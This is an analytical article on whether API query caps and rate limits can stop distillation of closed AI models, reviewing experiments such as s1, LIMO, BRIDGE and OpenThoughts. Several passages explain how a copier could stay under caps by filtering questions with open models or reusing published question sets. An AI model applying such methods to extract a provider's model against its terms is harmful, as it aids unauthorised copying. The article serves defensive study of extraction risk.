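# Query budgets and rate limits as a defence against distilling closed AI models

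## What is distillation through an API, and what does a query limit count?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a smaller one with little loss of performance. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its members benefit from the technique because they use it to make versions of their own flagship models that cost less to run. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accepts that the method is legitimate in itself. Disputes arise when the teacher's owner forbids it, and in the same post Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models against its terms.

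Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and anyone who has them can run the model. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and receive an answer. A prompt and its answer make up one exchange. Customers never receive the weights, but they can use the answers to train a student, a model that imitates the original. A provider could try to prevent this by rationing answers. Whether that works depends on how many answers it takes to train a useful copy and on what the ration counts.

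### How a student learns from answers

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They trained a student model to match the probabilities that another model gave to every possible label, rather than only its final answer. They called these probabilities soft targets. In one test, a speech model trained on only 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy on new audio using the correct labels, and 57.0% using soft targets from a model trained on all the data. Training on the full data gave 58.9%.

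A language model also produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that early APIs widely offered the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, before many providers restricted them. Most APIs now withhold the probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, which is slightly too strong a claim about the early APIs.

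What people now call distillation is closer to the method of Kim and Rush, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They worked on machine translation, and they let the teacher write out a whole translation and trained the student on that text as if it were the correct one. With a modern chat model the steps are much the same. Someone collects prompts, sends each to the teacher, stores the answers, throws out the bad ones, and then fine-tunes the student, which means training an already working model further on the new examples. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, write the quantity that this training pushes down, the loss, in one line:

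$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer of *T* tokens, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the answer before position *t*. At each position, the student predicts the next token from the prompt and the answer so far. If it gave the teacher's actual token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. The formula doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, so plain text is enough. Every token of the answer provides a training signal, which is why a long answer with the reasoning written out (a chain of thought) can teach the student more than a bare result.

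Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, which need not share the teacher's size or design. Recovering the teacher's weights is a different attack. *Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, and Libon and colleagues cite it as the reason many providers restricted log-probabilities. In distillation, the student can copy the teacher's behaviour to varying degrees, and it usually starts with substantial ability from its earlier training, so the theft doesn't happen at any particular exchange. A query limit can make the student worse, delay it, or make it more expensive.

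### Answers, grades and tasks

A teacher model can do more than write answers for the student to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on how developers train models after pretraining, describes the use of stronger models in nearly every part of that process, including writing new prompts and judging answers.

- **Writing training answers.** This is the procedure above. Each exchange gives one example, and the student's owner can reuse it for as long as he likes.
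- **Grading.** In reinforcement learning the student makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The teacher can be the scorer, working from a list of criteria. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used Claude in this way.
- **Generating tasks.** The teacher invents problems for the student to practise on. Anthropic says that the companies it accuses sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

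These uses require very different numbers of queries. Grading needs a new query for each attempt that the teacher scores, and a training run can involve a great many attempts. But if a program can check the solution to a generated task, the student can practise on it repeatedly without querying the teacher again. A query limit should therefore hurt grading most and task generation least.

How much each use contributes in practice is less certain. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that a teacher's answers matter mainly in supervised fine-tuning, the step described by the formula, and that grading with the strongest models is too messy and expensive to help much. His opinion is informed by building open models, but he is an outsider to the closed laboratories.

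### What a limit can count

A rate limit restricts use per minute, hour or day, while a query cap limits total use over a long period. Either can count requests or tokens and apply to an account, a person, a project or a whole organization.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits each organization's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists limits on requests and tokens per minute and per day, which explicitly apply to organizations and projects, not users. Google also applies its limits to projects, so a second API key (the password that a program presents) doesn't raise a customer's limit. None of the three companies sets these limits per person, but OpenAI suggests that developers who build products on its API cap each user's usage by the day, week or month, and consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap.

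Requests are easier to count than tokens, but customers can fit more work into each one. OpenAI advises customers who reach the request limit to combine several tasks in one request. Even without this, the amount of text per exchange varies widely. Lambert's textbook puts Stanford Alpaca, a well-known training set from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, or about 190 tokens per prompt. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts OpenThoughts 3, a set of worked reasoning from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or some 8,300 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 therefore has about 23 times as many prompts as Alpaca but about 1,000 times as much text. For the campaigns that Anthropic alleges, Interconnects guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

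Le and colleagues nevertheless budget in queries, for three reasons: some APIs set prices and rate limits per request, choosing a fixed number of examples is a simpler mathematical problem than filling a token allowance, and token counts vary with how a model splits text. These are good reasons for someone comparing training methods, but weaker ones for a provider who wants to know how much of its model's output has been taken.

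The period a limit covers matters even more. A limit of ten requests a minute hardly affects a person typing, but a script running nonstop can collect 14,400 exchanges a day, 432,000 in a 30-day month and more than 5 million in a year. The table shows how long a single account would need to collect as much material as each of the two training sets contains. The commercial figures are Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, though a new customer may start below them.

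| Ceiling | 52,000 answers, about 10 million tokens | 1.2 million answers, about 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests a minute | 3.6 days | 83 days |
| 4,000 requests a minute | 13 minutes | 5 hours |
| 400,000 output tokens a minute | 25 minutes | 17 days |

When answers are long, the collector reaches the token limit first, but can still finish in a little over two weeks. At Anthropic's highest standard limit of 2 million output tokens a minute, collecting the larger set would take three and a half days.

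Both companies also limit monthly spending, which comes closer to a query cap. Anthropic's standard caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. OpenAI's run from $100 to $200,000, and an organization qualifies for the top tier once it has paid $1,000. The small caps would constrain someone distilling a model, but the $200,000 cap would not, because it buys at least 10 billion tokens a month at any price up to $20 per million. OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to stop people from flooding the service, share it fairly and manage the load on its machines. It does not list preventing copying as a purpose, so this is not really a failure of design.

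### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

Whether a limit would stop an attacker depends on who he is and what he can do. Libon and colleagues propose describing him by three things. The query budget, *Q*, is the total number of calls he can make to the teacher. The data budget, *D*, is the number of distinct prompts he has available. The interface profile, *P*, covers what the API lets him send and see. They treat work on his own computers, such as filtering answers or training the student, as unlimited because the provider has no control over it.

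Earlier work mostly treated prompts and calls as a single budget, with one call for each prompt. Someone with 5,000 good mathematics problems and 20,000 calls can ask each problem four times and keep the correct answers. If they had 20,000 problems and only 5,000 calls, they would have to choose which problems to ask. The size of the training set alone would not distinguish these two cases.

The two budgets also take different resources to increase. Making more calls requires money and a way past the provider's limits. Adding prompts takes work, since a prompt is useful only if it draws out something the student lacks, and Lambert thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of distillation. A provider's quotas directly limit *Q* but not *D*, although an attacker who has the teacher invent tasks is using some of his query budget to enlarge his data budget.

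The interface profile covers what the user can control, how the provider processes the answers, and what the API returns. An API may let the user set the randomness of the answers, carry on a long conversation, or write the first words of the model's reply, a feature known as prefill. The provider may cut long answers short, filter them, or replace the model's raw reasoning with a summary. The API may return only the final text, or include log-probabilities and the model's calls to other software. Profiles change from one model to the next. Anthropic, for instance, supported prefill on earlier Claude models and removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. The same number of exchanges can therefore be more or less useful for distillation depending on the interface, and Libon and colleagues' experiments on a defence that alters the teacher's answers depend on this kind of detail.

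### Open APIs and research access

These limits operate in two different places. One is the commercial API, which is open to anyone in a permitted country who can pay. A provider with millions of users sees accounts and payment details and has to guess who is behind them. It also can't set the limits very low, because a company running a busy product on the API may legitimately send more requests in an hour than someone slowly copying the model sends in a week.

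The other is research access, where a developer lets selected outsiders study a closed model. The strictest form is an enclave, a controlled computing environment in which researchers work with the model while its weights stay inside. There are few users, and the operator knows who each one is. It can attribute every exchange to a person or project, keep a running total for the length of a study, and in principle inspect what the researchers take out. This makes a cap per person meaningful. However, researchers may well need a richer interface than customers get, with log-probabilities or raw reasoning, and each exchange then reveals more about the model.

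Much research access is looser than this and runs through ordinary accounts on special terms, so how well the operator knows who is asking depends on how well it checked at the start. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organizations, and that it has tightened verification for all three.

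## How few answers are enough to copy a narrow skill?

In early 2025 three research groups each made an ordinary open model good at competition mathematics by training it on between 817 and 17,000 worked solutions. If someone can do the same with a closed model's answers, a query cap would have to be very low to stop them. But researchers often collect far more answers than they train on, and a cap applies to every answer they collect. The open model may also have known most of the mathematics already, in which case the closed model's owner would have lost less than the scores suggest.

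### A thousand worked solutions

All three groups fine-tuned the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. They all tested their versions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model whose API returned its reasoning along with the final answer. They trained a student model on 1,000 solutions averaging 4,700 tokens, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The student's score rose from 8 questions out of 30 (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%), compared with 60.0% for Gemini. They then raised it to 17 with a method that did not involve Gemini. When the student was about to stop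 reasoning, they blocked the stop and inserted the word "Wait", which sometimes led it to find and fix a mistake.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used only 817 examples and report a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. This was not distillation from a single teacher. Their pool of solutions included official answers, work by human experts and the output of several models, among them the student itself and R1, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. A side experiment comes closer to what a copier would do. They took 500 questions from past AIME papers, had R1 solve them, and trained the student on the results. It reached 51.5%. (The project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a revised dataset and model from July 2025; these scores belong to the February version.)

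*Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, used 17,000 examples, nearly all of them solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another open Alibaba model. The student's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, and its score on medium-difficulty programming problems rose from 40.8% to 56.8%. An earlier run had reached the same 43.3% with only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, and much of the extra data was for programming. Adding programming answers lowered the mathematics score to 36.7%, and the team had to add harder problems of both kinds to restore it.

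NovaSky put the cost at $450, but that covers only renting eight H100s for 19 hours, not generating the answers. At the same hourly rate per GPU, training s1 would cost about $20.

The student in every row of the table is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Experiment | Teacher | Answers trained on | Answers collected | Training cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000, about 4,700 tokens each | 59,029 | 7 H100-hours | 26.7% → 50.0% |
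| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1.1 | DeepSeek R1 | 1,000 | at least 1,000 | same procedure | 26.7% → 56.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, LIMO | several models and humans | 817 | no count | – | 16.5% → 57.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, past AIME questions | DeepSeek R1 | 500 | at least 500 | – | 16.5% → 51.5% |
| NovaSky, Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | more than 17,000 | 152 H100-hours, $450 | 16.7% → 43.3% |

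The groups report different starting scores for the same student model. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each question, with some randomness, while Muennighoff and colleagues used a single attempt with none. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that scores can change significantly between runs, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long solution can change the rest of it. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but in every experiment the student's score rose by the equivalent of at least seven questions.

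AIME 2025 is a better check because the exam is newer than the student model. After training on 1,000 of R1's solutions (the s1.1 row), the student scored 50.0%, and GAIR-NLP reports 44.6% for LIMO. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples scored 49.6%. On this one skill, 800 times the data seems to have made almost no difference. The comparison is rough, though, because Muennighoff and colleagues list two quite different scores for DeepSeek's model on the 2024 exam, 72.6% and 58.3%. Developers also build datasets the size of DeepSeek's for general ability, which a mathematics exam doesn't measure.

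### Collecting many answers to keep a few

Muennighoff and colleagues put 59,029 questions to Gemini, about 59 for every one they trained on. They then cut the set down in three steps:

1. They dropped questions where the API had failed or the text was badly formatted, which left 51,581.
2. Two Qwen models, one of them the student, attempted the questions. The group discarded any that either model could solve, which left 24,496.
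3. They sorted these into subjects such as geometry and quantum theory, picked a subject at random, and drew a question from it with odds that favoured the longest reasoning. They repeated this until they had 1,000, counting 384 that they had accepted earlier from sources they trusted.

The choice of answers made a large difference. A student trained on 1,000 of the same Gemini answers picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. One trained on 1,000 spread evenly over subjects, ignoring difficulty, scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one question more than the selected thousand's 50%, but took more than 50 times as much computation. The test has only 30 questions, so the uncertainty is wide: the full set's true score could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than the selected thousand's.

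All 59,029 exchanges would have counted towards a query cap. Gemini wrote about 3,600 tokens of reasoning in each, or some 210 million in total, and the student model was trained on fewer than 5 million of them. A limit of 10,000 exchanges would have stopped the project as the group ran it.

It would not have stopped a copier who changed the order of the steps. The difficulty filter depends on the Qwen models' failures, not on Gemini's answers, so he could run it first and send Gemini fewer than half as many questions. Only the preference for long reasoning needs the teacher, and an open reasoning model could probably supply a rough substitute. Once someone has chosen the questions, a copier needs even fewer queries. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues gave the same 1,000 questions to R1 and trained on its solutions, which produced the better student in the table. Their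 question list is public, so anyone can now put it to a new teacher. At ten requests a minute, that takes an hour and forty minutes, compared with four days for the original 59,029 questions.

The project also used a second closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether each attempt by the two Qwen models was correct, and then to sort the surviving questions by subject. The judging alone would have taken roughly 100,000 calls if each judgement took one call. Anthropic may therefore have served more exchanges than Google, but the student trained on none of Claude's solutions. In that case, a count of exchanges would wrongly rank Anthropic as more exposed to distillation than Google.

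LIMO filtered more heavily. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve within a few tries. They then had R1 and other strong models attempt the rest repeatedly, and kept only those the models usually failed. A copier who did this with a closed teacher would need far more than 817 exchanges. He needs no provider's permission to use R1, because he can download it and run it himself.

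The choice of solutions matters as well as the choice of problems. For 500 of their problems, Ye and colleagues sorted the available solutions into five grades and trained a separate student on each. The student trained on the best grade, whose solutions had clear steps and frequent checking, scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the worst. NovaSky used a simpler method and discarded wrong answers. It compared mathematics answers with the published ones and ran programs against tests, and its model card (NovaSky, 2025) describes the responses as verified correct. The rejected answers would still have counted towards a cap.

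The length of the training examples can matter as much as their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut off their examples at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, the student's AIME score was 30.0% instead of 50.0%. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used 10,000 prompts and a smaller student, which scored 67.8% in mathematics when trained with the teacher's working and 31.4% when trained without it.

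### A budget fixed in advance

BRIDGE, a method by Le and colleagues, assumes the copier can send the teacher, GPT-4, at most *B* questions from a much larger set. The copier already has the correct answer to every question and can run a medium-sized open model, called the assistant, as often as he likes. The assistant is usually a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the final student has about half a billion or fewer.

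The assistant first trains on the correct answers to a tenth of the questions, without any help from GPT-4. It then attempts the others, and each question *x* gets a difficulty score, −log *p*(*y*\*), where *p*(*y*\*) is the probability that the assistant gave to the correct answer. As in the training loss, a lower probability gives a higher score. Picking only the hardest questions might spend the whole budget on one corner of the subject. To avoid this, the method groups similar questions into 16 clusters and divides the budget among them roughly by size, with a minimum for each. Within a cluster it ranks questions by

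$$s(x) = \alpha\,\bar{D}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{n}(x)$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the difficulty score rescaled from 0 to 1. The second term, $\bar{n}$, measures how far the question is from a few widely spaced starting examples, on the same scale. Le and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight. They send the top questions in each cluster to GPT-4 once each and ask for its reasoning as well as its answer.

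The assistant trains on those replies and then writes reasoning for the entire dataset. The tiny student trains on the assistant's text. The provider can count only the *B* exchanges.

With a budget of 10%, the assistant improved a great deal:

| Task | Assistant before | Assistant after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical codes | 58.0% | 86.1% | 94.3% |
| Law | 52.0% | 65.8% | 87.7% |
| Classifying central-bank statements | 55.3% | 70.8% | 71.0% |

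On the medical questions, raising the budget from 20% to 70% added only about four points, so a copier gets most of the benefit from the first 20%.

Le and colleagues emphasize the tiny students more, claiming gains of 28 to 41% for them. These are relative gains on low scores. Each question in the medical test has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The three students began at about that level and finished between 31% and 36%. The paper also claims that a student trained with 5% of the budget beats one trained directly on GPT-4's answers to everything. It did, scoring 30.3% against 27.0%, but neither student is much use, and someone who wanted a working copy would keep the assistant instead.

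It is hard to tell how many exchanges this took. A tenth of the medical dataset, which has more than 800,000 questions, would be over 80,000, but elsewhere the paper estimates costs for datasets of 10,000 examples, a tenth of which is 1,000. The law and central-bank datasets have only about 1,500 and 1,000 examples, so their budgets would be about 150 and 100. If that is right, about a hundred answers brought a small open model level with GPT-4 on a narrow classification job. That would be remarkable, but the result needs repeating with a proper count of queries, particularly as the paper gives the assistant's starting score in law as 52.0% in one table and 58.0% in another.

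BRIDGE is also limited because the copier needs the correct answers to compute the difficulty score. Le and colleagues suggest using the assistant's own uncertainty instead, but leave testing that to later work.

### Taught, or already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student had already seen plenty of reasoning in pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens of text, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that the number of examples a skill requires depends on how much knowledge the student already has and how well the examples demonstrate its use, rather than on how hard the skill is.

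Their most direct evidence comes from training an older Qwen model of the same size and design, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the newer model scored 57.1%. They attribute the gap mainly to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The older model presumably started lower too, so these final scores don't show how much each model gained. Still, the 817 examples were plainly not enough to make a model with weaker pretraining good at competition mathematics.

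The s1 data point the same way, because nearly half of it is wrong. A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others on purpose, since they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. If the student had been learning mathematical facts from these solutions, it should have absorbed a good many errors. (A solution can of course be sound for several pages and fail at the end.)

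The student also improved on tests that the examples didn't directly prepare it for. None of LIMO's training problems were in Chinese, yet the student's score on a Chinese high-school mathematics contest rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the student on 500 easy problems that R1 had solved. They report that switching to hard problems raised its AIME 2024 score by 16%, to 51.5%. If that means percentage points, the easy problems alone had brought the student to about 35%, twice its starting score. Since easy problems can't have taught it much advanced mathematics, that gain may have come from learning to write at length and check its work.

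The effect of changing the teacher suggests that the examples transfer real skill. When R1 replaced Gemini on the same 1,000 questions, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on Claude 3.7's solutions gave worse results than training on R1's, although Muennighoff and colleagues give no figures. If the examples only switched on an existing ability, it is odd that the choice among strong teachers matters so much. Ye and colleagues can answer that some demonstrations trigger the ability better than others, which their hypothesis allows. But this flexibility also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since anyone can blame a poor result on either the student's knowledge or the examples.

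Muennighoff and colleagues also let the untrained student answer repeatedly, up to 64 times, and took its most common answer. It still did worse than the trained student, so majority voting was not enough to match the effect of training. The untrained student could still have had the ability, because a correct method that appears in only one attempt out of twenty would lose the vote but could be strengthened by training.

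In BRIDGE, Le and colleagues' law assistant gained 1.2 points when they trained it on the correct answers to the full training set. It gained 13.8 points when they trained it on GPT-4's reasoning for a tenth of the questions. The reasoning clearly contributed something that the answers did not, perhaps knowledge of the law or perhaps a way of applying law that the assistant had already read.

The best test would use a skill that pretraining could not have supplied. BRIDGE's medical questions come closest here, because they concern the standard codes for diseases and drugs, and a model that has never seen a code can't work out its meaning by careful reasoning. The assistant started at 58%, so it had already learned many of them. The number of questions GPT-4 answered is uncertain, which affects how to interpret the result as well as the estimated cost. If it answered 80,000, its replies could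 have carried a large share of the missing facts. If it answered only 1,000, most of the rise to 86% must have come from better use of what the assistant had already learned, or from regularities in the coding systems.

For competition mathematics, the evidence best fits the view that the student already has most of the mathematics and learns a way of working from the teacher, with a better teacher passing on a better one. This works less well for small students. NovaSky found only modest gains in models with 7 and 14 billion weights. One trained on programming problems went from 42.6% to 46.3%, and the smaller models often repeated themselves.

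### What a cap could protect

If a thousand answers mainly bring out what the student already knows, a cap does little to prevent copying, but the provider also has less to lose. The copier would gain a skill that was already latent in a model he could download for free, and he wouldn't need a closed teacher to bring it out. R1's solutions worked better than Gemini's, and R1's weights are public. Limiting access to Gemini would have delayed Muennighoff and colleagues by a week at most.

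If the answers do transfer the skill, the provider loses something valuable within the first few hundred exchanges. A cap would have to be below 500 answers, because 500 R1 solutions took a student model to 51.5%. That cap would also stop a researcher from finishing a single run of MATH-500, a standard 500-question mathematics test that both groups used.

A cap is more useful when the student model lacks the underlying knowledge, as seems to have been the case for Qwen1.5 in mathematics. The copier must then obtain the knowledge as well as the manner of answering, and should need many more answers. Caps would therefore work better for skills that depend on material outside public training data, such as a company's private records or unpublished laboratory techniques. But a provider would have to keep revising the list of such skills, because it can change with each new student model. The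 same 817 examples that could not teach Qwen1.5 competition mathematics were enough to teach Qwen2.5.

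## How many answers does it take to copy a model broadly?

Copying a model broadly takes more answers than copying one skill, such as competition mathematics, and how many more depends on what counts as a copy. The student may sound like the teacher, match its scores on benchmarks (standard tests), or behave so similarly that a tester can't tell them apart. Thousands of answers are enough to make a student sound like its teacher, but nobody has shown that any number would make it indistinguishable from a leading model.

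### Similar, or impossible to tell apart?

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines the strictest standard through a game borrowed from cryptography. A referee secretly picks either the teacher or the student. A tester sends up to *q* prompts, the chosen model answers all of them, and the tester guesses which model it was. The tester's advantage is

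$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 0.5. The student counts as indistinguishable, up to a tolerance ε, if no tester of a stated type can exceed ε with *q* prompts and a computing budget *t*. The claim also holds only for a stated range of prompts. (Here *q* is the tester's allowance, which has nothing to do with the number of answers the copier collected.)

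Hasan tried this on two pairs of small open models. The first pair had a Qwen teacher with 3 billion weights and a student with half a billion. The second had a teacher with 3 billion and a student with 1 billion, both from Meta's Llama models. He wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including programming, summaries and questions that call for caution. He trained each student on its teacher's answers to 4,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

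To measure similarity, he used a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Training raised the Qwen student's average score from 0.788 to 0.862 and the Llama student's from 0.814 to 0.874. He also trained small classifiers to tell teacher from student. RoBERTa's accuracy on the Llama pair fell from 65.7% to 49.9%, no better than chance. DistilBERT was still right 54.5% of the time on the same student, so a student that one classifier can't distinguish from its teacher may still be distinguishable by another.

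In a harder test, a Llama model was given both answers to a prompt and had to identify the one from the Qwen teacher. It was right 65.8% of the time before training and 58.1% after. These figures exclude prompts where its choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed, which happened for nearly half of the prompts after training.

An accuracy of 58.1% is only slightly better than guessing, but this judge saw one prompt at a time, whereas the game allows many. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 prompts would identify the teacher about 95% of the time. The judge was also a 3-billion-weight model, and a stronger one would presumably do better. Four thousand answers therefore left the student some way from matching the teacher, even though the teacher was small enough to run on a laptop.

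Hasan also varied the number of answers used to train the Qwen student. The first 500 raised its similarity to the teacher to 0.834, accounting for more than 60% of the total gain, and each doubling after that added about 0.01. Agreement with the teacher on when to refuse a request didn't rise steadily. Picking the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most worked no better than sampling evenly across the categories. Careful selection had made a large difference in the mathematics experiments, but for broad imitation, covering the categories evenly seems to matter at least as much.

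A wrong answer can still get a high similarity score, since two texts on the same subject in the same style will look alike. This misled many people about the first attempts to copy ChatGPT.

### The imitation models of 2023

Stanford's Alpaca, one of several attempts in 2023 to copy a model broadly, used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Vicuna used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, and Microsoft's Orca used millions of answers with explanations. Vicuna's developers claimed it had reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

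Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They also compared training on a broad collection of conversations with training on a set aimed at a single task.

The broad collection had about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The group took all of this from the web without querying ChatGPT, so none of it would have counted towards a query cap. For the narrow set, they gave ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers.

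About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better, and GPT-4's judgements showed the same trends. However, the ratings hardly improved with more training data.

Style explains much of this. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time, so the student had little left to gain. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone before training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker with no background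 in the subject could easily miss that. The human comparison also excluded programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

Objective tests gave a different result. The group used MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, HumanEval, a programming test, and Natural Questions. Adding more broad imitation data brought little or no improvement on any of them, and some scores fell. The results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, show the contrast with narrow copying:

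| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. They estimate that imitation data amounts to perhaps a thousandth of pretraining data, too little to supply the knowledge a student lacks. Imitation data may even do harm, because training a student to state facts it hasn't learned can teach it to guess. Using a larger student helped far more than adding data. They think a student as weak as LLaMA would need an imitation set much closer in size to its pretraining data to match ChatGPT broadly.

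Six thousand questions can't contain most of the facts in the test, so after targeted training the student probably learned to answer briefly from what it already knew. The fall after broad training may also be partly due to style, since the test calls for answers of a few words and ChatGPT's conversations teach longer replies. The researchers suspect a conflict of this kind too. They also acknowledge that they used only simple fine-tuning, and that choosing prompts more cleverly or using ChatGPT to grade the student's attempts might have worked better.

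### What long reasoning changed

By 2025, copiers could start from better student models, and some teacher models included thousands of tokens of reasoning in each answer. The scores that had barely moved in 2023 rose substantially, at least in mathematics, programming and science.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training six smaller models on 804,745 examples, most of them generated while DeepSeek was building R1. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only correct ones. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and faced no query cap, but someone copying a closed model this way would need more queries than there are examples.

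The table compares three of the students with R1. It also includes a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, using only reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA, science | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
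| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about 87 to 91% of R1's score on each test and easily beat the model trained without a teacher. All the students trained on the same examples, so the wide spread in their scores comes from the students themselves. Buying more answers would not obviously close the gap for the smallest student.

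It is less clear how broad these copies are. Mathematics and programming make up three quarters of the examples and 92% of the tokens. General material such as writing, translation and factual questions accounts for 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics, science and programming, not on writing or general knowledge. The scores therefore show that training on 800,000 examples can copy much of R1's technical reasoning, but they don't show how much of its ability in other areas the students gained.

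### What ten times more data buys

The OpenThoughts project (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how results change with the amount of data, because its researchers published more than 1,000 controlled experiments. They trained one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples and found that its scores rose with the size of the set throughout that range. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

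Their published scores allow a rough calculation of the gain for each tenfold increase. The averages below cover three mathematics tests and three programming tests. Both training rows use the open model QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 17.3 |
| 31,600 examples in that subject only | 71.6 | 29.5 |
| 1.2 million examples across three subjects | 84.2 | 42.6 |

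Increasing the mathematics examples from 31,600 to 850,000 added 12.6 points, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. The first 31,600 examples had added twice as much. An eightfold increase in programming examples added 13.1 points, or about 15 for each tenfold increase. These are estimates, since the large run mixed subjects and used different training settings.

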